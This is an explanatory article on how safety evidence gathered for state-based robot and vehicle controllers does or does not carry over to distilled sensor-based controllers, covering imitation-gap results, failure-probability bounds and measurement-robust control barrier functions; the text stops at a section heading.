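# Transferring safety validation of learned controllers from full state information to noisy sensors

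## What is validated, what is deployed and what changes in between

A learned controller is a neural network that computes, many times a second, what a machine should do next, such as how hard a car should brake or where a walking robot should put its foot. Engineers usually train these networks in a simulator, where a robot can fall a million times without damage. The simulator also supplies exact information that the real machine will never have, such as the position of every pedestrian or the friction under each foot. Roboticists call this information the *privileged state*.

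A *state-based controller* computes its action from the exact state. It is relatively easy to train and check, but it can't be used on a real car, which has no way to obtain that state. The car instead uses a *sensor-based controller*, a different network that computes its action from camera images, lidar (laser range measurements) or other noisy readings, often from a short history of them. Engineers therefore gather much of their safety evidence on the state-based controller but deploy the sensor-based one. Transferring safety validation means working out how much of that evidence still holds for the deployed network and gathering the evidence that is missing.

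A sensor-based controller operates under *partial observability*, meaning that its readings do not determine the state. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a single camera image, which contains no velocity and may miss anything hidden behind another object. In the standard model, a partially observable Markov decision process, the system has a hidden state at each step, and the controller receives only an observation drawn at random from a distribution that depends on that state. The hidden state and the controller's action together determine the probabilities of the next state. A state-based controller chooses its action from the hidden state, while a sensor-based controller can use only the observations and actions so far, in practice usually the last few. The most it could infer from them is the *belief state*, the probability distribution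 over hidden states given everything observed so far.

A longer history can sharpen the belief, as when two images reveal a speed, but sometimes no history helps. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (Messikommer, Xing and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot whose state-based controller receives the distances to all surrounding obstacles, while its sensor-based controller has one forward-facing camera. The distance to an obstacle that never enters the camera's view is part of the *information gap*, the part of the exact input that cannot be recovered from the sensors.

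### Training a teacher, then a student

Engineers usually start by training a state-based controller, the *teacher*, in simulation. They generally use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. After checking the teacher in simulation, they train a sensor-based controller, the *student*, to imitate it, a step called *distillation*. They then install the student on the hardware.

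Distillation trains the student on paired data. At each simulated instant, the computer renders what the student's camera would show and computes, from the exact state, the action the teacher would take. Training adjusts the student to reduce the difference between its action and the teacher's. In a common variant called DAgger (dataset aggregation), the student's actions steer the simulation and the teacher only supplies the labels, so the data include the situations that the student's mistakes lead to. The teacher is removed after training. At deployment, *SOLO* (2026), a project on humanoid walking, also removes the other networks used only for training and every label that came from exact state. The remaining system runs 50 times a second, using input from a chest-mounted depth camera and the robot's sensing of its own body.

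The check in the second step is often modest. In the robotics projects described here, it is mostly a success rate, the share of simulated runs in which the machine completes its task. Most proofs of safety come from a separate literature on smaller networks and simpler systems.

Developers train an extra network that they will not deploy mainly because reinforcement learning from images needs a great many interactions with the simulator. Messikommer and colleagues point out that it needs still more when the network must learn to extract the state from images while learning what to do. *Learning by Cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) describes the two-network approach as separating learning to see from learning to act. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, the teacher learned to imitate a hand-coded autopilot, using a bird's-eye map with the true positions of lanes, vehicles,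 pedestrians and traffic lights. The student then learned to imitate the teacher using images from one forward camera.

The separation alone did not improve the student's performance. On navigation routes in an unfamiliar town and unfamiliar weather, a student that imitated the autopilot directly completed 20% of the routes, and one that imitated the teacher on the same recordings completed 16%. The success rate rose to 64% when the teacher labelled the situations the student had reached. It rose to 96% when the teacher instead supplied an action for every possible navigation command (turn left, turn right and so on), and to 100% with both methods. So, at least in this experiment, the teacher was useful because engineers could query it for labels in any situation. Chen and colleagues did not test a real vehicle.

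In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the method on hardware, using the four-legged ANYmal robot. In simulation, the teacher received noiseless data on the terrain around each foot, the contact forces and the friction. The student, trained to imitate it, had only joint sensors and an inertial unit, with two seconds of history. A similar student with a shorter memory, trained directly by reinforcement learning, never learned to balance. The imitation-trained student ran on the robot without further tuning and walked through mud, snow and running water, none of which the simulator contained.

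Current practice follows the same plan at a larger scale. *VIRAL* (Xue, Ben and colleagues, 2025) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk between two tables, put down one object, pick up another and turn round. The teacher is a small network that takes in 226 numbers per step, including the exact position of the objects relative to the hand and the forces on the fingertips. The student takes in 113 numbers on the robot's own joints, orientation and recent commands, plus a colour image processed by a large pretrained image encoder. Rendering those images slows the simulation at least tenfold, so the teacher does the trial and error without them. The teacher trained on 16 graphics processors and the student on 64. On the real robot, the student succeeded in 54 of 59 consecutive trials.

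*One Phase Is Enough* (Marangola, Bronars and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that drops the teacher and trains a robot arm's controller from images by reinforcement learning, with a pretrained image encoder kept frozen to limit computation. With equal computing budgets, it beat distillation on hardware in two of three tasks and tied in the third. If this approach spreads, part of the transfer problem disappears because there is no state-based controller to supply earlier evidence, but all the evidence must then come from validating the sensor-based network itself.

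### Three changes at once

Between the teacher in the simulator and the student on the robot, the input changes, the network changes and the world changes. It helps to keep these apart, because they damage different pieces of evidence. All three act inside the *closed loop*, the controller and the physical system together, in which each action changes what the sensors pick up next. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, write one step of the loop as

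next state = s + (F(s) + B·u(h(s, ξ)) + ε)·δ

Here s is the current state, F describes how the system moves by itself, u is the controller, B converts the controller's action into motion, ε is a disturbance and δ is the length of the time step. The sensor is h, and ξ stands for whatever else affects a reading, such as lighting and weather. The state-based case is the special case h(s, ξ) = s, where the sensor returns the state itself and ξ has no effect.

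Distillation changes the controller's input by replacing this perfect h with a camera or a lidar. Chen and colleagues' results give a fairly clean measurement of the effect, since teacher and student drove in the same simulator. On empty roads in the test town, in the newer of their two simulator versions, both completed every route in the kinds of weather used in training. In new weather, the teacher still completed every route, but the student completed only 70%. The teacher's map contains no weather, so testing the teacher in rain or low sun does not measure robustness to weather. The student's network was also larger, but it had matched the teacher in familiar weather, which suggests that the images caused the drop.

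Engineers try to prepare the student for bad sensor readings by corrupting the simulated readings it trains on. *Counterfactual Video Generation Enables Scalable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026) adds noise, dropouts, holes, false edges and offsets to simulated depth images. Xue and colleagues vary brightness, blur, camera position and camera delay. These lists include only the defects that someone anticipated.

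**The network.** The function u also changes, to varying degrees. The depth-camera humanoid just mentioned uses three-layer networks for both teacher and student. In *PIVOT* (2026), where two humanoids carry a load together through a narrow corridor, the student instead starts from GR00T N1.6, a pretrained model that maps images and language to robot actions. A proof that bounds every output of a small teacher does not bound the outputs of such a model.

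Teachers often need no memory, because the exact state already contains everything relevant, but students need it to make up for what a single reading lacks. When Lee and colleagues pushed their simulated robot sideways, a student with two seconds of history strayed 35.5% less than one with 20 milliseconds. Stored readings are part of the loop's state, so a safety argument must cover them too. In *From Privileged Control to Deployable Adaptation*, Niu, Hui and colleagues (2026) study a physical system with two state variables. Their deployed controller uses the difference between successive readings, so the loop they had to analyse has three. They note that a stability certificate must match the dynamics that engineers actually implement.

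Most projects change the input and the network at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each change degrades performance. *SOLO* instead distils the student while the input still includes exact terrain data, and replaces those data with estimates from the onboard sensors only in a later stage. Measuring performance after each stage would separate the two effects.

**The world.** On hardware F, B and ε take their real values, and h changes a second time, from a rendered camera to a physical one. The difference in behaviour between a simulator and the system it represents is the *simulation gap*. Marangola and colleagues measured it on distilled students, with the same trained networks on both sides of the comparison:

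| Task for the robot arm | Success in simulation (1,024 runs) | Success on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 96.4% | 100% (20 trials) |
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 93.6% | 30.0% (30 trials) |
| Insert a peg with 2 mm clearance | 78.5% | 23.3% (30 trials) |

The hardware figures come from the best of three training runs, so if anything they overstate the method's performance. The simulated score is a poor predictor of performance on the real arm, which should worry a safety engineer. Scores for the cube and the T-shaped block differ by less than three points in simulation but by seventy on the real arm.

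### Evidence for a state-based controller

A simple case makes it easiest to compare the kinds of safety evidence. A vehicle approaches a stationary obstacle at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration, or 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m. A state-based controller applies full braking when the exact distance falls to 11 m, so the vehicle stops with 1 m to spare. Engineers can use several kinds of evidence to support the claim that this rule is safe.

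One method is to compute *reachable sets*. The reachable set at a given time contains every state the closed loop can be in at that time, from a given set of starting states. Software usually works step by step, computing a larger set that is certain to contain this one and checking that the larger set never touches the obstacle. A backward version starts from the collision, encloses all states that could lead to it, and checks that no permitted starting state is among them. If either check succeeds, it proves that no permitted starting state leads to a collision within the time considered, for any disturbance within the assumed limits, provided the model of the vehicle is right. A failed check may only mean that the enclosing set was too large, since each step adds some slack. Even with perfect sensing, the proof depends on the model. If the brakes deliver 4.5 m/s² instead of 5, the vehicle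 needs 11.1 m to stop and the proof does not apply to it.

A *control barrier function* can establish safety without following trajectories. It is a function of the state that is non-negative on the safe set, and a limit on how fast it may decrease keeps the system inside that set. For the braking vehicle, a natural choice is the distance to the obstacle minus the current stopping distance, which is the clearance that would be left if full braking began now. It equals 1 m when the rule triggers and stays at 1 m until the vehicle stops. The guarantee has no time limit, but the controller must satisfy the condition on the rate of decrease in every safe state, and evaluating that condition requires the true distance and speed. Engineers also build the condition into a *safety filter*, a component that changes a proposed action only when the action would violate the condition. The filter also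 needs the exact state.

Statistical testing needs no equations, but it cannot give certainty. If 1,000 independent simulated approaches end without a collision, then with 95% confidence the true collision probability is below about 0.3%, or three divided by the number of failure-free runs. This assumes that the tested controller is the one in use and that the runs are a fair sample of the *operating conditions*, the stated range of places, weather, speeds and tasks that the safety claim covers. Running enough trials for a tight bound is practical in simulation but not on hardware. Lee and colleagues' robots completed four one-hour competition missions without a failure, but at the same confidence level the true rate could still be as high as three failures in four hours. Xue and colleagues report 54 successes in 59 trials, which is consistent with a true success rate between roughly 81%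 and 97% if consecutive trials on one robot count as independent.

The last approach, *falsification*, deliberately searches for failures. Akinwande and colleagues divide the starting states into cells, simulate many samples from each, and mark a whole cell unsafe once a single trajectory from it ends in a confirmed violation. Other methods steer the search towards near misses. One confirmed collision refutes the safety claim for the simulated system. A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence of safety, because it yields no probability of failure unless the samples were random, which would make the search a statistical test.

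Proofs of the first two sorts exist mainly for state-based controllers. In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues still described the vision-based case as largely open, because nobody has a formula for h when the sensor is a camera. An assurance case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, may draw on all of this evidence, but each piece of evidence depends on its own assumptions.

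### The braking rule with a real sensor

Suppose distillation has gone perfectly, so the student brakes exactly when its estimate of the distance falls to 11 m. The estimate comes from a camera, and the brakes respond 0.1 s after the camera exposes the image. This is an ordinary delay, equal to two control steps for the robot arm that Marangola and colleagues run at 20 steps a second.

At 10 m/s the vehicle covers 1 m in that time. Braking begins at 10 m, the vehicle needs 10 m, and it comes to rest touching the obstacle. The delay has used up the whole margin. Any overestimate of the distance now causes a collision, because the true distance is then already below 11 m when the estimate reaches it. With a delay of τ seconds and an overestimate of e metres, the clearance at the end is

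1 − 10τ − e metres

and a negative value means an impact. At τ = 0.1 the clearance is simply −e, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at √(10e) m/s. An overestimate of half a metre, less than 5% of the range, gives about 2.2 m/s, or 8 km/h. The vehicle, its brakes and the obstacle are exactly as they were in the proof, and the student has copied the teacher's rule without error.

Exact information tends to produce thin margins, so a margin of 1 m is less artificial than it may look. Two-stage training is still standard in CARLA, and in *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) examined the handwritten expert that serves as the teacher there. The expert forecasts collisions from the exact outlines and motions of other road users and brakes when it predicts one. They observe that such an expert, given noise-free speeds and accelerations, can plan confidently with minimal safety margins, while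 the student that copies it has to act under much greater uncertainty.

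## Why a safe controller with full information can produce an unsafe one without it

In the braking example, the student reproduced the teacher's rule exactly, and only its distance estimate was wrong. Often the student cannot copy the teacher exactly. Suppose a parked van blocks the lane and a cyclist is about to ride out from behind it, on the left in half of the simulated runs and on the right in the rest. The teacher's input includes the cyclist's position, so it steers round the van on the clear side. The student's camera shows only the van, so the image is the same in both cases.

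Write full left as −1 and full right as +1, and suppose that training minimises the squared difference between the student's steering, a, and the teacher's. The average loss over the two cases is

½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1

which is smallest at a = 0. The student drives straight into the van, which the teacher never does. More data or a larger network would not help, because squared error always favours the mean of the teacher's actions over all the states that fit the reading.

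Students that choose among a few discrete actions fail differently. Their training usually minimises cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the student gives less probability to the teacher's action. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved that the best such student averages the teacher's action probabilities. Faced with the van, it steers left or right equally often, so it misses the van but steers to the cyclist's side in half of the runs. Always choosing the same side does no better. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026), which concerns programs that choose what to measure before they classify something, gives a general limit that holds for any network. For each reading, a student can match the teacher at most as often as the teacher takes its most common action, which is 50% of the time for the van.

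### Why the teacher never looks first

A careful driver who couldn't see past the van would stop, or edge forward until the view opened. The training data contain neither action, because the teacher already has full information and gains nothing by looking. Weihs and colleagues call the difference between the teacher's behaviour and the student's the *imitation gap*, and it remains even when the student imitates the teacher as well as it possibly can.

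In a four-door version of one of their examples, the first door hides a reward of 1 but opens only with a code that the student would have to find by trial and error. One of the other three doors, chosen at random, hides a reward of 2, and each of the remaining two gives a reward of −2. The teacher's input includes the location of the door with the reward of 2, so the teacher opens that door immediately. A student that imitates the teacher without this information opens one of the three at random and averages −2/3, although finding the code would have guaranteed a reward of 1.

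*IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in driving. An expert driving in clear weather can see far ahead and keep its speed. A car that imitates those recordings in fog ought to slow down, but the recordings contain no examples of this. Grislain and colleagues tested this problem in a 13 × 13 maze where the expert always received the goal's position and the imitator received it only at close range. The imitator never learned to search. When the expert had the same short view, imitation quickly reached the best score possible with that view. They then used a simulator built on recorded human driving and added a penalty for every time step with a collision or a wheel off the road. Combining imitation with reinforcement learning on that penalty, which supplies information the demonstrations lack, mitigated the failures.

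Weihs and colleagues' remedy, ADVISOR, decides state by state how far to rely on the teacher. An auxiliary network tries to predict the teacher's action from the student's readings. The student imitates the teacher where the prediction succeeds and learns from reward where it fails. *Look Before You LEAP* (2026), which is about vision models rather than robots, points out that the teacher's action can be perfectly predictable at a point where the student should have stopped to gather information. ADVISOR then gives imitation full weight, so the student keeps the bad action.

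A teacher whose input includes hidden traffic can approach every blind junction at full speed and brake late, only when a car is coming. The student can copy that approach exactly, but by the time its camera shows the crossing car, it can no longer stop. An engineer who checked the student's safety by comparing the two controllers' actions during the approach would miss this danger, because the actions match.

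### When the readings settle the state

*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that distillation can miss a good sensor-based controller even when one exists and training data are unlimited. The paper measures sensor quality by a number γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 the reading identifies the state, and lower values allow different states to produce more similar readings. For any γ strictly between 0 and 1, the paper constructs a one-step problem with two states, two readings and two actions in which the distilled student's reward is at least (1 − ε)(1 − γ)/4 lower than that of the best sensor-based controller. The highest possible reward is 1, and ε can be arbitrarily small. At γ = 0.8 this minimum shortfall is about 0.05.

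Training a student only on the teacher's action labels can make it unsafe, because the labels give the best action in each state but not how bad the other action would be. Suppose a sensor reading leaves a 90% chance that the road is clear and a 10% chance that a pedestrian is on it. The teacher's labels for that reading are then 90% "drive on" and 10% "brake", and a student trained to match them drives on nine times out of ten. Braking every time would be far better, since a needless stop only delays the car by a few seconds.

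Cai and colleagues also give a condition that rules this out, called the *deterministic filter condition*. The first reading must determine the starting state. After that, the previous state, the last action and the new reading must together determine the current state. A student with a memory can then always track the state. The condition holds, for example, when each reading could have come from only one state, or when the last few readings and actions together identify the state. Cai and colleagues prove that, under this condition, distillation finds a nearly optimal controller using data and computation that grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. If the reward is at most 1 per step, and the student's decoder has probability at most ε of making any mistake in a run of H steps, the expected total reward falls by at most Hε.

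The van fails the condition at the first image, and even a robot walking alone may not satisfy it. Song and colleagues trained networks to predict the exact state of simulated walking bodies from up to five consecutive camera images. The networks still made errors, mostly in the first steps of a run. For the humanoid, the mean squared error was 0.82 for the left ankle's angular velocity and 0.006 for the left elbow's angle, on a scale where always guessing the average scores about 1. Imperfect training may explain part of the error, but speeds are hard to estimate from a few images, and a walking controller needs them.

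### From ambiguous readings to a failure probability

Since perfect decoding is unrealistic, Song and colleagues measure how far a system falls short of it. Their *decodability error* at a given step is the average of 1 − max b(s), where b(s) is the probability that the belief state assigns to state s. This is the chance that the best guess about the current state is wrong, even for an observer who makes perfect use of all past readings and actions.

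Their Lemma 3.1 turns this into a bound on behaviour. It compares the probability distributions over whole trajectories that the teacher and the student produce. The distance between them is the *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. For a run of H steps,

distance ≤ 2(d₁ + … + d_H) + (e₁ + … + e_H)

Here d is the decodability error at each step, averaged over the runs of an ideal student that uses the exact belief. The term e is the error in the real student's learned belief, summed over all states and averaged over that student's own runs. It includes the error caused by remembering only the last few readings.

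At each step, the student in the lemma draws a state at random from its belief and does what the teacher would do in that state. If the belief is exact, the true state, given the readings, is a random draw from the same distribution. Each draw misses the most probable state with probability d, so the student acts on a wrong state with probability at most 2d. The proof then replaces the teacher with the student one step at a time and adds up the differences.

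Song and colleagues apply the lemma to expected reward, but a safety version follows directly. A collision is an event, so its probability under the two controllers can differ by no more than the total variation:

P(student fails) ≤ P(teacher fails) + 2(d₁ + … + d_H) + (e₁ + … + e_H)

This assumes that both controllers run on the same system with the same sensors, so it does not cover the simulation gap.

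Suppose a run lasts 200 steps (ten seconds at 20 steps a second), the student's belief is exact, and the best guess is wrong only once in 10,000 steps. The sum is then 2 × 200 × 0.0001 = 0.04. If validation showed that the teacher fails in 0.1% of runs, the inequality guarantees only that the student fails in at most 4.1%, and almost all of that figure comes from the sum rather than the teacher's failure rate. For the sum to add at most 0.1 percentage points, the decodability error could be no more than one in 400,000.

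Song and colleagues constructed a system in which errors do accumulate, as the upper bound allows. It has two states, one of which is chosen at random, independently, at each step. The sensor reports the wrong state with probability q. The teacher always matches its action to the true state, but a student, however long its memory, gets all H steps right with probability at most (1 − q)^H. With q = 0.0001 and 200 steps, even the best student makes at least one mistake in about 2% of runs, half of what the bound allows. If a single mistake causes an accident, the student has an accident in all of those runs and the teacher never has one.

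Predictable motion helps a great deal. Suppose the sensor identifies the state with probability 1 − δ and otherwise returns an arbitrary reading. If the system moves deterministically, further readings narrow the belief and the motion does not widen it again. Song and colleagues prove that the decodability errors then shrink exponentially, so their sum stays of order δ however long the run. Pedestrians and gusts of wind move with some randomness, so this result does not cover systems that include them.

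The lemma does not cover the most common kind of student, one that outputs an average action. With the van ahead, a student that samples from its belief picks a side, while one trained on squared error averages the two sides and hits the van. Even harmless averaging makes the bound uninformative. If the student steers 0.01 degrees differently from the teacher at every step, their trajectories never match exactly, so the total variation is 1. Song and colleagues trained their experimental students on squared error, so the lemma explains those students' behaviour only by analogy. Continuous actions need a bound based on how far the student's actions differ from the teacher's, and engineers have to measure that difference.

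### Motor noise and smoother teachers

Decodability error also counts ambiguity that doesn't affect the teacher's action. A braking controller needs to distinguish 10.9 m from 11.1 m, but not 30 m from 31 m. Song and colleagues therefore define an *action-prediction error*, the chance that the best guess about the teacher's action is wrong, and show that it can replace decodability error in the bound. For a teacher that always takes the same action in the same state, it is never larger than decodability error. The amount of ambiguity that matters thus depends on the teacher as well as the sensors.

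The researchers tested the theory on a simulated two-legged walker, dog and humanoid, with camera images as input. Without motor noise, students trained by DAgger, a distillation method in which the teacher labels the situations the student reaches, performed best on all three bodies. They also trained faster than controllers that learned from images by reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then added random noise to every action of the humanoid and the dog, with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. As the noise increased, reinforcement learning generally outperformed distillation by a wider margin. Increasing the student's memory from two images to four did not help distillation, though it sometimes helped reinforcement learning. This fits the two-state example, in which past readings are useless because the system has since changed at random.

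Next they trained teachers at five noise levels from 0.1 to 0.5 and distilled each one into a student in an environment with noise of 0.2. Some teachers trained at higher noise levels produced better students than the teacher trained at 0.2, by a large margin for the humanoid and a modest one for the dog. The benefit disappeared when the environment had no noise.

A likely reason is that actions that work only when executed precisely tend to fail with a noisy motor. A teacher trained with one learns to pass a pillar at a comfortable distance and to act similarly in states that look alike, so confusing those states does less harm. Song and colleagues found that teachers whose actions were easier to predict generally had better students, but they present the idea as a proof of concept, and their noise was artificial. The result still complicates validation, because the teacher that performs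 best in the deployment conditions may have a worse student.

### Drift into unfamiliar states

Ordinary copying errors make matters worse, even when the sensor readings are informative. In plain imitation, or *behaviour cloning*, the student trains only on situations that the teacher reached. If the student steers a car slightly too far to the right, the next image shows the car nearer the kerb than in any recording. The student's next action is then close to a guess, and the car may drift further. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) notes the same problem in manipulation, where one different push changes the contacts and observations that follow.

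The standard bound for cloning shows how little a small training error guarantees. Messikommer and colleagues give it as

teacher's return − student's return ≤ 2√2 · r · √ε / (1 − γ)²

where return is the total reward, r is the largest reward in one step, and ε is the average divergence between the two controllers' action distributions in the states the teacher visits. In this formula γ is a discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, the right-hand side is 283. Returns in that setting lie between −100 and 100, so no two controllers can differ by more than 200, and the bound guarantees nothing.

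DAgger repairs the drift, because its training data include images from near the kerb, labelled with the steering that leads back. Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Realizable Students from Unrealizable Teachers*, give its bound, in terms of cost, as

student's cost ≤ teacher's cost + u · T · ε + a constant

for T steps, where u limits how much one wrong action can add to the later cost and ε is now the smallest imitation loss the student can achieve on the collected data. The extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the run. But u is small only if the system can recover from a mistake. For a car already at its stopping distance, a single wrong action can cost a collision.

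More labelling does not drive ε to zero either. Kim and colleagues split ε into a part that a better network could remove and a part caused by states that look the same to the student. They argue that DAgger makes the second part grow with every round because conflicting labels accumulate. Their formula cannot be right as it stands, because it lets the error grow without limit, while bounded actions can only disagree by a limited amount. But the weaker claim that extra labels from the same teacher cannot resolve the conflict still holds.

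Experimental results are consistent with this. Song and colleagues varied the length of a run from 50 to 450 steps and found that error increased strongly with length for cloned students and less so for DAgger students. Earlier work on similar tasks, where student and teacher had the same information, had found that error depended little on length. Messikommer and colleagues flew a simulated quadrotor among four pillars with a forward camera. Every teacher succeeded in over 98% of flights, but cloned students succeeded in only 5% and DAgger students in 8%, because the pillar they had to avoid was often out of view. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, ran the most direct test by repeating their training with students that received the same information as the teacher. Every method then matched or approached the teacher's performance.

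All of this can happen even when the average imitation loss is low. Suppose the action is braking, from 0 to 1, and one image in 10,000 shows a child stepping into the road. A student that never brakes for these children but is otherwise perfect has an average squared error of 0.0001. A student that brakes for every child but is off by a harmless 0.01 in every image has the same average error. At 20 images a second, the first student fails to brake for a child about every eight minutes. Situations that never occur in training are worse because, as *Look Before You LEAP* points out, they don't contribute to the loss at all.

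### Changing the teacher or the queries

If the problem is that the teacher relies on information the student lacks, one remedy is to train a different teacher. Messikommer and colleagues train the teacher and student together and reduce the teacher's reward wherever the two disagree on an action. Rendering camera images for every step would be slow, so a third network predicts the student's action from the teacher's input. Another training term pulls the teacher's actions directly towards the student's.

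The teachers adjusted their behaviour in sensible ways. The quadrotor teacher learned to point its camera in the direction of flight, although it did not need the camera itself. In a maze where the student could not tell the path from lava, the teacher took the long way round. A robot arm learned to keep a drawer handle visible to the camera, and its student opened the drawer in 88% of trials, compared with 61% without the adjustment and 34% with DAgger. The quadrotor student succeeded in only 46% of trials, up from 38% without the adjustment, so its teacher's near-perfect record would still have been a very poor guide to the student's safety. Any evidence gathered on the original teacher also no longer applies, because the adjusted teacher behaves differently.

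Kim and colleagues keep the teacher unchanged but limit when the student queries it. In their example, a coin is in one of three closed boxes. The teacher walks straight to the right box, so a student that queries it at every step gets contradictory directions and hesitates. Their method, CritiQ, queries the teacher only in states that the teacher's own runs do not cover. A second network, trained to distinguish teacher trajectories from student ones, identifies these states. A companion method uses reinforcement learning and starts its trials from states the teacher passes through while recovering from the student's mistakes. Kim and colleagues report better results than standard distillation in simulation and on real robots. However, the second network detects unfamiliar states, which may not be the dangerous ones, and querying the teacher less often does not give the student the coin's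 location.

RAIL, a method by Mammadov and colleagues, removes the extra information from the teacher's input during training. Developers can do this by hand, for instance by deleting obstacles outside the camera's view, but RAIL learns what to remove. One network compresses the teacher's observations into short codes, and another does the same for the student's. The networks are trained to produce similar codes for observations from the same moment and different codes for observations from different moments. Information that only the teacher receives cannot help with this matching, so the codes tend to omit it. A single controller is then trained on the teacher's codes with reinforcement learning, and at deployment it runs on the student's.

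Mammadov and colleagues compared the methods on three simulated navigation tasks. In Corners, only the teacher's input shows which corner of a grid is the target. In TunnelVision, the teacher receives all neighbouring cells, while the student receives only the three in front of it. CollectHealth takes place in a three-dimensional room.

| Method | Corners: teacher / student | TunnelVision: teacher / student | CollectHealth: teacher / student |
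|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 100% / 24% | 100% / 12% | 100% / 28% |
| DAgger | 100% / 38% | 100% / 15% | 100% / 84% |
| Student-informed teacher | 93% / 37% | 95% / 74% | 93% / 49% |
| RAIL | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 99% / 98% |

RAIL's teacher has to search the corners itself, so it demonstrates searching, which an ordinary teacher never does. The researchers checked this by training a separate network to predict the target corner from the teacher's codes, and it was right 25.4% of the time, against 25% for guessing. When they let reinforcement learning adjust the codes as well, the hidden information leaked back in and the student's success in Corners fell to 28%. The student-informed method lowered the teacher's own success. Mammadov and colleagues think this is probably because task reward and imitation are hard to balance and the result is sensitive to the weight of the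 penalty. Messikommer and colleagues consider the method robust to that weight, though their drawer results ranged from 77% to 95% across four settings.

For safety evidence, RAIL's small gap between teacher and student matters more than its high scores, because it means that tests of the teacher also provide evidence about the student. The support for this small gap is still thin. All the experiments ran in simulation, training needs matched pairs of teacher and student observations, and Mammadov and colleagues offer no formal guarantee that the student can reproduce everything the teacher does. Each score averages five training runs with 100 test episodes each. Even 500 independent episodes without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.6%, six times the teacher's rate in the 200-step example.

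## Building an allowance for sensor error into the controller

The braking rule in the example left no room for delay or error. If engineers know the maximum of each, they can correct the rule without retraining anything. Suppose the range estimate is never wrong by more than 0.5 m. The vehicle travels 1 m during the 0.1 s delay, and the estimate can be up to 0.5 m too high, so the vehicle should apply full braking when the estimate falls to 12.5 m instead of 11 m. The true distance is then between 12 and 13 m. After the 0.1 s delay it is between 11 and 12 m, and the vehicle stops with 1 to 2 m to spare.

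The proof for the exact-state rule applies again, because braking never starts at a true distance of less than 11 m. However, the vehicle now brakes early even when its reading is perfect. Allowing for speed errors makes it brake earlier still. If the vehicle is travelling at 10.5 m/s when its estimate is 10 m/s, it needs about 1.1 m more to stop.

This calculation was easy because the vehicle can only brake and there is only one obstacle. Machines that also steer, balance or fly need a more general method, and most work on such methods starts from control barrier functions.

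### The barrier condition and the safety filter

Call the barrier function h. For the vehicle, it is the clearance that full braking would leave. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, write the system's motion as f(x) + g(x)·u, where f is how the state x changes by itself and g(x)·u is the effect of the action u. The rate of change of h then also has two parts, and the barrier condition is

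L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u ≥ −α(h(x))

Here L_f h is the rate at which h changes if the controller does nothing, and L_g h is the change in that rate per unit of action. The function α is zero at zero and increases with h. Therefore h is allowed to fall quickly well inside the safe set, but it must not fall at the boundary.

At every control step, a safety filter considers the actions that satisfy the condition and picks the one closest to what the main controller proposes. This is a small optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and a linear constraint, so an onboard computer can solve it in under a millisecond.

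For the vehicle at 10 m/s, with α(h) = h, the condition simplifies to

acceleration ≤ h/2 − 5

in metres and seconds. When h is 10 m, the vehicle may hold its speed but not accelerate. When h is 1 m, it must brake at 4.5 m/s² or harder, and when h is zero it must brake at the full 5 m/s².

If the filter instead uses a distance estimate that is 0.5 m too long, it computes an h that is 0.5 m too large. Keeping this h non-negative allows the true h to fall to −0.5 m, so the vehicle can hit the obstacle even though the filter works as designed.

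### Tightening the condition

Dean and colleagues impose a stricter condition at the estimated state, which guarantees that the original condition holds at the true state. Moving every term of the barrier condition to the left-hand side gives a function c(x, u). Safety requires c ≥ 0 at the true state x, but the filter can only compute c at the estimate x̂, which lies within a distance ε of x.

The derivation needs a limit on how quickly each part of c varies with the state. Let A, B and C be the *Lipschitz constants* of L_f h, α(h) and L_g h, meaning the most that each can change when the state moves by one unit. Between the estimate and the true state, c can then change by at most (A + B + C‖u‖)·ε, where ‖u‖ is the size of the action. Subtracting this worst case gives the measurement-robust condition:

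L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)·u − (A + B + C‖u‖)·ε ≥ −α(h(x̂))

An action that satisfies this inequality also satisfies the original one at every state within ε of the estimate, including the true state. With ε = 0 the two conditions are the same. The term with C makes the inequality harder to satisfy for large actions, because their effect is uncertain. It also turns the optimisation into a second-order cone program, which is slightly harder to solve, though standard software still solves it quickly.

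For the vehicle with an error only in distance, A and C are zero and B is 1. The condition becomes acceleration ≤ (h − 0.5)/2 − 5, so the filter subtracts half a metre from the estimated clearance, as in the hand calculation.

The proof assumes that the error bound holds at every reading and that f and g describe the machine correctly. It also assumes that a single reading determines the state, so the only problem is extracting the state accurately. The theorem therefore does not cover the information gap, such as when a cyclist is hidden behind a van.

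Dean and colleagues also use the condition to work out how accurate perception must be. At a given estimate, some action satisfies the condition if ε is smaller than the larger of two ratios, ‖L_g h‖/C and (L_f h + α(h))/(A + B). If ε is below the first ratio, a large enough action satisfies the condition. If it is below the second, no action is needed. A perception team could use this bound as a specification. However, the first ratio assumes that the controller's actions can be arbitrarily large, while real brakes and motors have limits.

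### From a simulated Segway to a real one

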